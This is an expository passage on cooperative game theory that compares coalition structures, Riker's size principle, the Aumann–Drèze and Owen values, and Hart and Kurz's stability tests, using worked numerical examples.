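When the newcomer would otherwise work alone, equal sharing can prevent mergers that would raise the total, but it never leads to one that lowers it. Insiders admit a newcomer only if the newcomer's contribution, m, is above their average worth. The newcomer then receives the new average, which is below m, and joins only if that is more than they could earn alone. So m must also exceed what they could earn alone, and the merger raises the total. If the newcomer instead leaves another coalition, the total can fall, because the former partners may lose more than the newcomer's share.

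### No division of 9 satisfies every pair

The core of the 0–8–9 game is empty. Each of the three pairs must receive at least 8 in total. Adding these amounts gives 24 but counts every player twice, so the three players together need at least 12. The grand coalition earns only 9. The earlier test for symmetric players gives the same answer, since a pair earns 4 per member and the grand coalition only 3.

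The pair is not stable either, because player 3 can offer 4½ to player 2 and keep 3½. Maschler's prediction therefore requires players 1 and 2 to close their deal before player 3 can make that offer.

### Why not offer the third player one half?

Players 1 and 2 seem to have a better option than excluding player 3. They could offer player 3 a payoff of ½ and split the remaining 8½, getting 4¼ each. Player 3 would otherwise get nothing, so all three would gain.

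Aumann and Drèze consider this offer and reply that the insiders would not risk it, because the situation becomes "wide open" once player 3 joins the talks. Player 3 can refuse the ½ and propose a pair with player 2 in which player 2 gets 5 and player 3 gets 3. Player 1 must then outbid this proposal, and player 2 is not bound to the original plan. The talks could end in a pair that leaves out one of the original insiders.

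Whether the insiders should make the offer depends on how likely player 3 is to refuse the ½ and open up the talks. Suppose open bargaining would give each insider 3 on average, and call the probability of refusal p. Each insider then expects 4¼ − 1¼p from making the offer, compared with a certain 4 from staying silent, so the offer is worth making only if p is below 20%. In Aumann and Myerson's version, the insiders consider offering 4, which would leave them 34 each, and they could accept a risk of up to 40%. The reply is therefore convincing when the extra gain is small and the newcomer is unpredictable, but it is not a general reason to refuse newcomers.

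It also makes an odd pair of assumptions about commitment. Players 1 and 2 must be able to make their deal final, or player 3 could break it up after lunch, yet they must be unable to sign a deal that stays in force while they talk to player 3. Both assumptions can hold if forming the pair uses up the opportunity, for example because the two players do a job for 8 and take the money. They are harder to reconcile if the players only sign a contract at lunch, because a contract that can withstand player 3's offers afterwards should also withstand them during negotiations.

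If players 1 and 2 can first commit to share equally and to accept only offers that both approve, excluding player 3 is no longer their best choice. Their bloc already has 8, so only the extra 1 is open to bargaining with player 3. Splitting that 1 equally between the bloc and player 3 gives payoffs of 4¼, 4¼ and ½, which is also the Owen value when players 1 and 2 form a bloc. A simple contract can enforce the commitment. Players 2 and 3 would get 4¾ between them under this deal and 8 if they formed their own coalition, so a penalty above 3¼, payable to player 1, removes the incentive to do so. The same holds for players 1 and 3, with the penalty payable to player 2.

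A binding promise from the newcomer would work equally well. For example, two business partners who fear what a third partner might demand can instead hire that person at a fixed wage. The employee adds 1, is paid ½ and has no say in how the partners divide the rest.

Such contracts restore the total of 9 but not the equal split. Each member of the first pair gets 3¾ more than the latecomer, so everyone still has a reason to pair up quickly. More generally, Ray and Vohra find that being able to renegotiate agreements can restore efficiency when coalitions do not affect one another's payoffs. Maschler's argument thus explains waste among players who can make a quick final deal but cannot build on a partial one.

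### The outsider in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory

For the three-player majority game, von Neumann and Morgenstern had already found the division (½, ½, 0), in which two players split everything equally and the third gets nothing. Their solution, now usually called a stable set, is a set of divisions. One division dominates another if all the members of some coalition prefer it and the coalition's worth is enough to cover their shares. No division in a stable set dominates another in the set, and each division outside the set is dominated by at least one inside it.

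The divisions (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½) form such a set. Moving from one to another helps one player, hurts one and leaves one unchanged, so no pair prefers the move. Under any other division of 1, including the equal split of ⅓ each, at least two players get less than ½, and those two would both prefer to form a pair and take ½ each. In every division in the set, two players share equally and the third gets nothing, but the set does not determine which two share.

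Lucas (1966), in *n-Person Games with Only 1, n-1, and n-Person Coalitions*, finds a symmetric solution of this kind for every game in which only the grand coalition and coalitions one player short of it earn anything. In his solution to the 0–8–9 game, two players get equal payoffs of between 4 and 4½, and the third gets between 0 and 1, which is never more than the 1 that player adds. The solution includes (4¼, 4¼, ½), the division Maschler's insiders are afraid to propose, but excludes the equal split, because players 1 and 2 can leave together and take 4 each.

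All of Lucas's divisions add up to 9. The threat that a pair might form makes the shares unequal, even if nobody carries it out and wastes a unit. Aumann and Drèze note that von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution implicitly takes account of which coalitions might form, even when the players are dividing the grand coalition's worth. In Maschler's argument, by contrast, the pair actually forms, and the players forgo the ninth unit.

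To keep its advantage, a pair must also have the right to refuse a low-surplus player. In the three-player majority game in Abe (2016), *Hedonic Games with Externalities*, each member of a pair gets ½ and the outsider gets 0, while each player in the grand coalition gets ⅓. If anyone may join a coalition, the outsider joins to get ⅓. If the members must agree, they refuse, because each would lose ⅙. A political party may have this right to refuse, unlike an organization open to all.

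### Riker's size principle

The political scientist William Riker centred a theory of politics on excluding unneeded members. In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), he argued that only minimum winning coalitions occur in zero-sum games with side payments, rational players and perfect information. In similar social situations, he expected people to form coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger" (quoted in Damiani, 2026, *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"*).

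In a zero-sum game the winners gain exactly what the losers lose. Every member who joins the winners leaves fewer people to take from, and a coalition of everybody wins nothing. Riker concluded that if the worth of a winning coalition falls or stays constant as it grows, only the smallest winning size can last. If the worth first rises and then falls, he ruled out the sizes beyond the peak.

The average-worth rule is stricter than Riker's reasoning when an added player raises a coalition's worth. For example, three players in a five-player zero-sum game might be able to win 30, and four might be able to win 32. Under Riker's reasoning, the coalition of four can form because its worth is higher. Players who share equally would stop at three, since they would get 10 each and a fourth member would reduce that to 8.

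The total payoff in a zero-sum game is always zero, so exclusion transfers money without wasting any. Riker's principle therefore cannot show whether small coalitions are inefficient. According to Damiani, Martin Shubik, a game theorist who reviewed the manuscript for its publisher, thought that Riker relied too heavily on the zero-sum assumption and that much of the analysis would hold without it. The 0–8–9 game partly supports Shubik. The pair still excludes the unneeded player, but this now lowers the total payoff, and the pair would stop doing so if that player added more than 4.

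Butterworth, in *A Research Note on the Size of Winning Coalitions* (1971), argued that a member whom a winning coalition doesn't need might pay to stay. Damiani, in *The Development of Positive Political Theory* (2026), gives Butterworth's example. Five players are in a zero-sum game in which three can win 30 from the other two, four can win 20 from the fifth, and all five together win nothing. Four winners who share equally get 5 each. If three of them expel the fourth, they get 10 each, while the fourth joins the losers and gets −15. But the fourth can offer each of the others 6 to stay. The payoffs are then 11, 11, 11 and −13, so all four are better off than after the expulsion. Butterworth concluded that theory can limit how many members of a winning coalition come out ahead, but not how many members it has.

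Riker replied that this gives three players 33 when the rules allow a coalition of three only 30. The additional 3 comes from the fourth member's payment to stay in the coalition, but that player has a better option. Under Butterworth's deal, the fourth player loses 13 and the fifth loses 20, a total of 33. If these two join forces, they can limit their combined loss to 30 under the rules. They could, for instance, lose 12 and 18, which would leave both better off.

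Shepsle (1974), in *On the Size of Winning Coalitions*, objected that neither side had based its claims on a definite solution concept. He first applied the stable set to Butterworth's game. In this solution, three players gain 10 each and the other two divide the loss of 30, each losing between 10 and 20. A coalition of four can produce only the extreme case, in which the fourth member loses 10 and the fifth player loses 20. Shepsle then added the requirement that each member be able to answer a partner's threat to leave with a threat of their own. Only a coalition of three met this requirement, with equal gains for the winners and equal losses for the losers. He examined only five-player games.

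Richard McKelvey and Richard Smith gave a simpler and more general argument in an unpublished 1975 comment, which Damiani describes. They required that every subgroup of a coalition receive at least what it could earn by itself. Suppose a coalition of s symmetric players is worth v(s). However it divides this, its subgroups of t members receive (t/s) × v(s) on average, so they can all receive at least v(t) only if v(s)/s is at least v(t)/t. If the worth per member falls as a winning coalition grows beyond its minimum size, some subgroup of any larger coalition will gain by expelling the rest. In Butterworth's game, the subgroups of three in a coalition of four get 15 on average, but each could earn 30.

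This gives the average-worth rule stronger support because it no longer assumes equal shares. The insiders may divide the worth however they like, and a payment from the unneeded member cannot sustain the larger coalition. However, the result requires a condition on the worths that Riker had not stated. Hardin (1976) likewise judged Riker's proof inadequate for zero-sum bargaining games in general and found the principle valid only for a very restricted class of them.

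Riker himself expected larger coalitions when information is poor. He imagined a body of 101 members in which 51 votes win. Two loyal blocs have 48 votes each, and five members are uncommitted, so each bloc needs three of those five. A bloc that cannot be sure who will accept should make more than three offers. If each uncommitted member has a 90% chance of accepting, three offers secure the majority 73% of the time and five offers 99% of the time. The fourth and fifth offers therefore raise the chance of winning, even though the bloc won't need the extra two votes if all five members accept.

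## Dividing the gains within a given coalition structure

At Maschler's lunch, the two players split their 8 equally because nothing distinguished them. Partners usually differ, and one may have better prospects elsewhere. Theorists therefore take a coalition structure as given and ask what each player should get in it. Aumann and Drèze gave one answer in 1974, and Guillermo Owen gave another in 1977. The two answers differ over how much money there is to divide. Players cannot compare coalition structures until they know what they would get in each. Hart and Kurz (1983), in *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions*, therefore adopted Owen's answer as the first step in a theory of which coalitions form.

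### The Aumann–Drèze value

For a fixed coalition structure, Aumann and Drèze look for a rule that assigns payoffs to the players in every game. They impose four axioms, adapted from the requirements that single out the Shapley value. Two carry over unchanged: null players receive nothing, and payoffs add up when games are added together (additivity). The other two now apply within each coalition:

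- Relative efficiency: the members of each coalition in the structure receive exactly that coalition's worth.
- Symmetry: if players trade roles without anyone changing coalition, they trade payoffs too. Symmetric players in the same coalition therefore receive the same.
Aumann and Drèze prove that exactly one rule satisfies all four for any given structure. It gives each player the Shapley value of the game played inside their own coalition. To compute it, one uses the Shapley formula with the size of that coalition in place of n and sums only over groups within it.

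The proof breaks every game into simple pieces. In each piece, some group T obtains a fixed amount α if all its members are present, and nothing otherwise. By additivity, it is enough to determine the payoffs in these pieces. Players outside T are null and get nothing. If T lies inside one coalition of the structure, its members share α equally. If T's members are spread over several coalitions, none of those coalitions obtains anything, so by relative efficiency and symmetry every member of T gets zero.

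Because of this last step, gains that require players from different coalitions do not affect anyone's payoff, even as a threat. In the earlier game, A and B could earn 90 together, A and C 80, and B and C 70. If A and B form a pair, the Aumann–Drèze value gives them 45 each, even though A could earn more with C than B could.

Aumann and Drèze examined six solution concepts, and the value was the only one with this property. The other five, which include the core and the nucleolus, all depend on the same calculation of what some members S of a coalition could get by recruiting outsiders T and paying them their current payoffs x:

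v*(S) = the maximum of v(S ∪ T) − x(T) over all groups T of outsiders.

C currently gets nothing, so A could claim 80 by working with C, and B could claim 70. Together, these claims exceed the available 90 by 60. The nucleolus deducts 30 from each, which leaves A with 50 and B with 40.

A coalition member whom the others need in order to win can also get less when those others have outside opportunities. Aumann and Drèze give an example in which player 4 has two votes, players 1, 2 and 3 have one each, and three votes win a prize of 1. Suppose players 2, 3 and 4 form a coalition and player 1 stays alone. Within the coalition, players 2 and 3 cannot win without player 4, so the Aumann–Drèze value gives player 4 ⅔ and the other two ⅙ each. But players 2 and 3 could also win with player 1. The nucleolus takes this into account and gives player 4 only ½, with ¼ each for players 2 and 3.

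### Equal players with unequal pay

The symmetry axiom does not require symmetric players in different coalitions to receive the same payoff. In the 0–8–9 game, all three players are interchangeable, but if players 1 and 2 form a pair and player 3 is alone, the Aumann–Drèze value is (4, 4, 0). Player 3 gets nothing only because the other two are together. If four symmetric players formed two pairs, all four would get the same payoff.

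A difference in partners can have the same effect. Suppose a game theorist adds 100 at one university, an equally good one adds 60 at another, and neither university earns anything without a game theorist. If each university is a single player, the Aumann–Drèze value pays the two game theorists 50 and 30. If they swapped jobs, each university's output would stay the same, but their salaries would swap.

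Competition would remove this difference. The university that pays 50 could hire the other game theorist for 40, and both would gain. Aumann and Drèze show that, in the core, interchangeable game theorists at different universities earn the same salary if some university has no game theorist. That salary is at most the smallest amount a game theorist adds at any university that employs one, which is 60 here, and at least what one would add at a university without one. The unequal pay is therefore plausible only if people cannot easily change coalitions.

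### The Owen value

Owen's rule divides the worth of the grand coalition, with the coalitions in the structure bargaining over it as blocs. Like the Shapley value, it averages each player's marginal contributions over orders of arrival, but it uses only the orders in which each bloc's members arrive consecutively (Casajus, 2006, *An efficient value for TU games with a cooperation structure*). One can draw such an order by randomly ordering the blocs and then the members within each bloc.

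With a pair and a single player, four of the six possible orders remain. In the 0–8–9 game, they give:

| Order of arrival | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Average | 4¼ | 4¼ | ½ |

In the two missing orders, player 3 arrives between players 1 and 2 and adds 8. Excluding these orders lowers player 3's average contribution from 3, the Shapley value, to ½. By forming a bloc, players 1 and 2 prevent player 3 from completing a pair with only one of them.

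In general, suppose there are m blocs and player i belongs to one with b members. Then

The Owen value divides the gains among players who are already grouped into coalitions. It gives player i the average of what i adds to the players who arrive before i, taken over all orders in which the members of each coalition arrive together. If there are m coalitions and i belongs to coalition B, which has b members, then Owᵢ = Σ Σ [h! (m − h − 1)! / m!] × [(s − 1)! (b − s)! / b!] × [v(Q ∪ S) − v(Q ∪ S without i)]. The first sum runs over every set of h coalitions other than B, and Q contains all the players in those coalitions. The second sum runs over every group S of s members of B that includes i. The function v gives the worth of a group, which is the total its members can obtain together.

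The outer sum runs over every set of h other blocs that could arrive before i's bloc, and Q contains all the players in those blocs. The inner sum runs over the subsets S of i's own bloc that contain i, and s is the size of S. The first fraction is the probability that exactly those h blocs arrive before i's bloc. The second fraction is the probability that i arrives right after the other members of S and before the rest of the bloc.

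The same calculation for the game with A, B and C uses four rows of the earlier table of arrival orders. If A and B form a bloc, A gets (0 + 90 + 80 + 50)/4 = 55, B gets (90 + 0 + 40 + 70)/4 = 50, and C gets (30 + 30 + 0 + 0)/4 = 15. Without the bloc, the Shapley value gives them 45, 40 and 35. The bloc therefore shifts 20 from C to A and B, and the total stays at 120.

The next table compares the two values when players 1 and 2 are together and player 3 is alone.

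| Game | Shapley value in the grand coalition | Aumann–Drèze value | Owen value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–8–9 game | (3, 3, 3) | (4, 4, 0) | (4¼, 4¼, ½) |
| Three-player majority game | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | (½, ½, 0) | (½, ½, 0) |
| Only all three together obtain 1 | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | (0, 0, 0) | (¼, ¼, ½) |

The values agree in the majority game because the pair already obtains the grand coalition's full worth. In each of the other two games, the Aumann–Drèze payoffs add up to 1 less than the grand coalition's worth.

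The Owen value equals the Shapley value when every player is alone, and also when all players are in one bloc, since that bloc has nobody to bargain against. The Aumann–Drèze value also equals the Shapley value in the grand coalition, but when every player is alone it gives each only what they can earn alone, which is zero in all three games.

### Harsanyi's paradox

In the game where the three players obtain 1 only by acting together, players 1 and 2 would each get ⅓ if they bargained separately, but as a bloc they get only ¼ each. John Harsanyi described this effect in 1977, and game theorists call it Harsanyi's paradox. It is awkward for a theory in which players form blocs to strengthen their position.

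The loss arises because the Owen value treats the bloc as a single player, so players 1 and 2, who each had a veto before they joined forces, now share one. Neither the bloc nor player 3 can earn anything without the other, so each side gets ½, and players 1 and 2 have to split the bloc's half.

A bloc can still help its members if it can earn enough without the outsider. Suppose a single player earns nothing, a pair earns a, and all three together earn b. The bloc gets a and half of the remaining b − a, so each member gets (a + b)/4, compared with b/3 in the grand coalition without blocs. The members therefore gain from forming a bloc if a is more than a third of b.

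If the pair can divide only what it earns on its own, each member gets a/2. The two then gain by leaving only if a is more than two thirds of b, which is also when the core is empty. For example, if a pair earns 5 and all three players earn 9, each member of the pair gets 3½ as part of a bloc but 2½ as part of a separate coalition. The equal share is 3, so two players would want to form a bloc but not a separate coalition.

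The paradox also depends on the bargaining procedure. Vidal-Puga (2003), in *A bargaining approach to the consistent value for NTU games*, describes a mechanism that leads to the Owen value. Vidal-Puga (2012), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the “right to talk” in bargaining among coalitions*, instead lets every player keep the same chance of making proposals after joining a bloc. The blocs then bargain with weights equal to their sizes. When the three players can obtain 1 only by all cooperating, the pair gets ⅔ and player 3 gets ⅓, so the pair no longer loses by forming a bloc. In the 0–8–9 game, the pair gets two thirds of the extra 1, which raises each member's payoff from 4¼ to 4⅓.

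Vidal-Puga finds that this removes the paradox in convex games, in which a player's marginal contribution never falls as a coalition grows. But the situation has to justify the weights. If three countries must all agree to a treaty and two of them send a joint delegation, that delegation may well count as one party. If the two keep separate seats and only coordinate, weights based on size are more realistic. The paradox also matters less when players cannot choose their bloc, as when a country's regions are represented in international talks by their national government.

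### Separate producers or bargaining blocs

The two values reflect different ideas of what a coalition structure is. For Aumann and Drèze, each coalition divides only its own worth. If two players in the 0–8–9 game form a pair, they have 8 to divide, and the ninth unit is lost. Hart and Kurz assume that the players will still obtain the full 9. They write, as quoted in Besner's *The grand surplus value* (2022), "we assume as a postulate that society as a whole acts efficiently". The players then bargain on two levels, among the coalitions and within each one.

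Casajus calls the coalitions productive units under the Aumann–Drèze value and bargaining blocs under the Owen value. Magaña and Carreras (2018), in *Coalition formation and stability*, distinguish the two values by what happens after the coalitions form. The Aumann–Drèze value applies when the players then stop bargaining, while the Owen value applies when they form coalitions to improve their position before everyone eventually joins the grand coalition.

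When buyers form a cartel, it can greatly change how they and the seller divide the gains. In *A Bargaining Game with Coalition Formation*, Montero Garcia (1998) studies a seller with one object and two buyers. Suppose the object is worth 60 to the weak buyer and 100 to the strong buyer. In her model, when talks are unlikely to break down, the strong buyer ends up with the object. The seller gets about 80 if the buyers act separately and about 50 if they form a cartel.

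The cartel is worth zero by itself because neither buyer has the object. The Aumann–Drèze value therefore gives all three players nothing, as if the cartel refused to deal with the seller. The Owen value gives the seller 50, the strong buyer 35 and the weak buyer 15. This is much closer to the purpose of a cartel, because the weak buyer never gets the object but receives a payment for not pushing up the price.

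The Owen reading also suits a trade union negotiating with an employer, since both sides expect work to continue. The Aumann–Drèze reading better suits two companies that will serve separate markets, or a government that has taken office and owes the opposition nothing. Maschler's argument also requires this reading. Which reading fits depends on whether the groups can still make a deal with one another after they form.

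Whether a division into groups can be wasteful depends on how the groups are interpreted. Under the Owen value, payoffs always add up to v(N), so forming a bloc can only move money between players. Under the Aumann–Drèze value, a partition can also raise or lower the total.

Hart and Kurz's postulate is a problem when the grand coalition is not efficient, because the Owen value then distributes the worth of a coalition that the players have good reason not to form. In the pairs game with four players, the Owen value for two pairs gives each player 1½, while the Aumann–Drèze value gives each player 2, so merging the pairs would be inefficient.

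The values also differ in whether a coalition's members are affected by how outsiders group themselves. Suppose four players obtain 1 only if all cooperate, and players 1 and 2 form a bloc. If players 3 and 4 bargain separately, there are three parties, and the Owen value gives players 1 and 2 a sixth each. If players 3 and 4 also form a bloc, there are two parties, and players 1 and 2 get a quarter each. The Aumann–Drèze value gives players 1 and 2 nothing in both cases, because it depends only on what they can obtain without players 3 and 4.

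Neither value depends on how a coalition formed. Casajus gives an example in which two productive players can form a bloc only through a null player who connects them. The Owen value gives the null player nothing, though one could argue that this player deserves some of the gain for connecting the other two. A partition shows only that the three belong together, so Casajus replaces it with a network that shows who is linked to whom.

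### Making outside options count

The Aumann–Drèze value ignores members' opportunities outside their coalition, which often matter in negotiations even after the coalition has formed. Aumann and Drèze themselves call it "perfectly reasonable" for a coalition to base its division on these opportunities. Later writers allowed them to affect the shares but kept the requirement that each coalition divide exactly its own worth.

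Harald Wiese proposed such a value in 2007. In the version in *Applied cooperative game theory* (Wiese 2010), all players arrive in random order, including those outside the coalition. Each player gets their marginal contribution to everyone who has already arrived, except that the last member of each coalition to arrive gets whatever remains of that coalition's worth. In the game where A and B earn 90 as a pair, if C arrives first and A second, A gets 80 and B gets the remaining 10. If C arrives first and B second, B gets 70 and A gets 20. If C doesn't arrive first, whichever of A and B arrives later gets the full 90. Averaged over all orders, A gets 46⅔ and B gets 43⅓.

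Casajus (2009), in *Outside options, component efficiency, and stability*, starts from the idea that splitting a coalition should affect all players who stay together equally. If A and B leave C, they should both gain or both lose the same amount compared with the Shapley value in the grand coalition. This gives each member i of a coalition B with b members

χᵢ = φᵢ + [v(B) − the sum of φⱼ over all members j of B] / b.

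The Shapley value gives A and B 45 and 40, which is 5 less than the pair earns. Each therefore receives an extra 2½.

| Division when A and B form a pair | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann–Drèze value | 45 | 45 | 0 | 90 |
| Wiese value | 46⅔ | 43⅓ | 0 | 90 |
| Casajus value | 47½ | 42½ | 0 | 90 |
| Nucleolus | 50 | 40 | 0 | 90 |
| Owen value | 55 | 50 | 15 | 120 |

The standard test case is a market for gloves, in which only a matching pair has any value. Casajus and Kohl (2013), in *Applied Cooperative Game Theory*, consider two owners of left gloves and four owners of right gloves. Two matched pairs form and earn 1 each. The Aumann–Drèze value gives each left-glove owner ½, even though two unmatched right-glove owners would be willing to take the partner's place. The core gives each left-glove owner the full 1, which leaves nothing for the partner whose right glove the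 pair needs. The Wiese value and the Casajus value fall in between, at 0.72 and 0.80.

As markets grow, the intermediate values seem to approach the core. Wiese calculates that when there are two right gloves for every left glove, a matched left-glove owner gets 0.67 in a market with one left glove, 0.85 with ten and 0.97 with a hundred. The Aumann–Drèze value stays at ½ however large the market is. This equal split is hard to defend if people can change partners, but easier to defend if each pair has already signed a contract fixing equal shares.

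Wiese also applies these ideas to the German election of 2009. He assumes that the only possible governments were the Christian Democrats with either the Social Democrats or the liberal FDP. This is the same game as one left glove and two right gloves. If the Christian Democrats govern with the FDP, the FDP's share is ½ under the Aumann–Drèze value, ⅓ under the Wiese value and ¼ under the Casajus value. The FDP received 5 of the 16 ministries, or 31%. Wiese compares this with the Casajus value, but the Wiese value is closer. One cabinet is too little evidence to choose between the two, and both depend on his assumption about which governments were possible.

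Counting outside options can, oddly, give a null player a negative payoff. Suppose players 1 and 2 could earn 1 together, but player 1 is in a coalition with player 3, a null player. Their coalition earns nothing, so anything player 1 gets for the missed opportunity with player 2 must come from player 3. The Casajus value gives player 1 a payoff of ¼ and player 3 a payoff of −¼.

Casajus and Kohl do not consider this a problem, because the coalition would not last, since player 3 could get zero by leaving. This reply works if the value is part of a theory of which coalitions form, but it does not help someone dividing the proceeds of an existing coalition that nobody can leave. *Null players, outside options, and stability* (Casajus and La Mura, 2023) proposes a different rule for games in which adding players never lowers a coalition's worth. This rule gives null players zero. In the example,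 player 1 must then also get zero, because the coalition has nothing to distribute.

### Sharing the total of the best partition

All these rules take the partition as given. Béal and colleagues instead propose that the players share the highest total any partition could earn, v̂(N), a requirement they call cohesive efficiency. They imagine a social planner who chooses the partition with the highest total and then decides what each player receives. In a superadditive game this total is v(N), which the Shapley and Owen values also distribute. In the pairs game with four players, the planner would distribute 8 instead of 6.

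Their transport network shows why it might be unwise to choose a partition before dividing the gains. Players 1, 2 and 3 can earn 3, 0 and 2 alone. Players 1 and 2 can earn 5 together, 1 and 3 can earn 3, 2 and 3 can earn 4, and all three can earn 6. Two partitions are efficient, each with a total of 7. If player 1 works alone and players 2 and 3 work together, the Aumann–Drèze value is (3, 1, 3). If player 3 works alone and players 1 and 2 work together, it is (4, 1, 2). Players 1 and 3 would therefore disagree about which partition to use.

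Béal and colleagues study two ways to divide the 7. The first is the Shapley value of the superadditive cover, in which players 1 and 3, for example, have a worth of 5 because they can earn that much by working separately. This gives (3⅓, 1⅓, 2⅓). The second is the Shapley value after raising only the grand coalition's worth, from 6 to 7. Each player gets their original Shapley value plus a third of the extra 1, which gives (3, 2, 2).

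Player 2 does better under the second rule because that rule still assumes that players 1 and 3 waste 2 when they are together. Adding player 2 to that pair then looks more valuable than it would if the two could separate. This is a reason to prefer the superadditive cover when every group is free to split up. In this example, however, the cover's division requires payments between coalitions. Player 1 earns 3 alone but should receive 3⅓, so the other two have to pay the difference out of their 4. Under (3, 2, 2), each coalition in either of the best partitions receives exactly what it earns.

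The Shapley value of the cover is the only rule that combines cohesive efficiency with Roger Myerson's axiom of balanced contributions. This axiom requires that, for any two players, each would lose the same amount if the other left the game. However, no rule that divides the best total, as cohesive efficiency requires, can satisfy additivity.

A two-player example shows why additivity can fail when the players choose their partition. Suppose there are two games, and in both the players earn nothing alone. In the first, they lose 1 by working together, so their best total is 0. In the second, they gain 1 by working together, so their best total is 1. When the games are added together, the players earn 0 whether or not they work together. Additivity would require their payoffs to sum to 1, but there is nothing to share. The players can choose a different partition for each separate game, but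 must use the same one for both when the games are combined.

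## Which coalition structures survive: the four tests of Hart and Kurz

Hart and Kurz use the Owen value to work out what every player would get in every partition, then look for partitions that no group of players would want to leave. They developed the method in 1983 and applied it to particular games in *Stable Coalition Structures* (1984).

A group leaves only if all its members end up better off. Their payoffs can depend on how the other players regroup, so any test of stability needs an assumption about what those players do next. Hart and Kurz considered four such assumptions.

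### What the deserted players do

Hart and Kurz defined their tests through auxiliary games, which made them hard to apply. Abe (2019), in a paper also called *Stable Coalition Structures*, restated them as direct conditions. Let φᵢ(P) be player i's payoff in partition P. Suppose a group T considers leaving. It can form one new coalition or several, and Q is the way it divides itself. P passes a test if no group can make all its members better off by leaving. The tests differ in when a departure counts as a success:

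- α: T has a single arrangement Q for which φᵢ(Q ∪ R) > φᵢ(P) for every member i and every partition R of the other players.
- β: For every partition R of the other players, T has some arrangement Q, possibly a different one each time, for which φᵢ(Q ∪ R) > φᵢ(P) for every member i.
- γ: All members of T gain if the partners they desert split up into single players and every other coalition stays as it was.
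- δ: All members of T gain if the partners they desert stay together and every other coalition stays as it was.

Abe's example has eight players in three coalitions, {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8}. Players 3 and 4 leave to form a pair. Under γ, players 1, 2, 5 and 6 end up alone. Under δ, players 1 and 2 remain a pair, and so do 5 and 6. Players 7 and 8 stay together in both cases. Under α and β, the six others may regroup in any of 203 ways, including ways that separate 7 and 8, and players 3 and 4 can either pair up or each be alone. For α, one of these two choices must be better for both of them in all 203 cases. For β, the choice that is better for both may differ from case to case, as if they could see what the others did before choosing.

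The γ and δ assumptions come from games in which every player names a coalition. In the γ game, a coalition forms only if all its members name it. In the δ game, all players who name the same coalition end up together, even if other members of that coalition named a different one. If players 1 and 2 name {1, 2, 3} but player 3 names {2, 3}, everyone is alone under γ, while players 1 and 2 form a pair under δ. The γ game fits a contract that is void unless everyone signs, and the δ game fits a political party that continues after a member defects.

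A departure that succeeds under α also succeeds under β, and one that succeeds under β also succeeds under γ and δ, since γ and δ each specify one of the possible reactions. So a partition that passes γ or δ also passes β, and one that passes β also passes α. In general, passing γ does not imply passing δ, or the reverse. But if a merger between other coalitions never hurts a player, every partition that passes δ also passes γ, because a group has no more to gain by leaving when the deserted players scatter than when they stay together. When payoffs depend only on a player's own coalition, as under the Aumann–Drèze value, all four tests give the same result.

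### Majority games

In a symmetric majority game, every player has one vote and a coalition with more than half the votes gets 1. Abe tabulates the Owen payoffs in an earlier paper. In the table below, 12 / 3 / 4 means that players 1 and 2 form a coalition and players 3 and 4 are each alone.

| Partition | Payoffs | A group that would leave |
|---|---|---|
| 123 | ⅓ each | Any two, for ½ each |
| 12 / 3 | ½, ½, 0 | None |
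| 1 / 2 / 3 | ⅓ each | Any two, for ½ each |
| 1234 | ¼ each | Any three, for ⅓ each |
| 123 / 4 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0 | None |
| 12 / 34 | ¼ each | Any three, for ⅓ each |
| 12 / 3 / 4 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅙, ⅙ | 3 and 4 as a pair, for ¼ or ⅓ each |
| 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 | ¼ each | Any three, for ⅓ each |

In 12 / 3 / 4, the pair has two votes and needs one more for a majority. If the three parties arrive in random order, the pair completes the majority unless it arrives first, so its payoff is ⅔, or ⅓ per member.

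Every departure in the table benefits the players who leave, whatever the remaining players do, so the partitions they leave fail all four tests. A single player gains nothing by leaving the four-player grand coalition, because the leaver gets 0 if the other three stay together and ¼, the same as before, if they scatter. But a bare majority gains by leaving, because it still wins the whole prize and splits it among fewer members. Once such a majority has formed, its members already receive the most that anyone gets in any partition of three or four players, so the player left out can find no partner for a new coalition.

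Abe reports that Hart and Kurz found the same pattern with five players. The partitions 123 / 4 / 5 and 123 / 45 pass all four tests, and every other kind of partition fails all four. This agrees with Riker's principle that winning coalitions should have no unneeded members.

The pattern does not hold with seven players, where four votes win. In 1234 / 567, each of the four winners gets ¼. If player 4 leaves and players 1, 2 and 3 stay together, the result is 123 / 4 / 567. Any two of these parties have a majority, so each party gets ⅓, and player 4 does not have to share. 1234 / 567 therefore fails δ, although it contains a bare majority. If players 1, 2 and 3 each go alone instead, player 4 gets only 1/10, less than the ¼ from staying.

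### One strong player and three weak ones

An apex game has one strong player and several weak ones. The strong player wins with any weak partner, and the weak players can win on their own only if they all unite. With four players, this is the voting game from Aumann and Drèze's example, where three votes win and the strong player has two. In the next table, player 1 is the strong player and the payoffs are Owen values. The weak players are interchangeable, so they can swap places in the coalition structures shown.

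| Partition | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1234 | ½ | ⅙ | ⅙ | ⅙ | None |
| 123 / 4 | ⅔ | ⅙ | ⅙ | 0 | None |
| 12 / 34 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | None |
| 12 / 3 / 4 | ⅔ | ⅓ | 0 | 0 | α, β, γ, δ |
| 1 / 234 | 0 | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | α, β, γ |
| 1 / 23 / 4 | ⅓ | ⅙ | ⅙ | ⅓ | None |
| 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 | ½ | ⅙ | ⅙ | ⅙ | None |

The results for γ and δ match those that Abe reports from Hart and Kurz. The two tests give different results for the alliance of the weak, 1 / 234. Suppose player 2 leaves it to join player 1. If players 3 and 4 then separate, player 2 gets ⅓, the same as before, and has no reason to move. If they stay together, player 2 gets ½. Players 3 and 4 as a bloc could win with either player 1 or player 2, so those two share equally. When 3 and 4 are separate, player 1 could win with just one of them but player 2 could not, so player 1 gets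 the larger share.

Hart and Kurz found that, with five or more players, only the alliance of all the weak players passes γ, and no partition passes δ. In the five-player game, where player 1 has three votes and four votes win, players can cycle through partitions under δ without settling on one.

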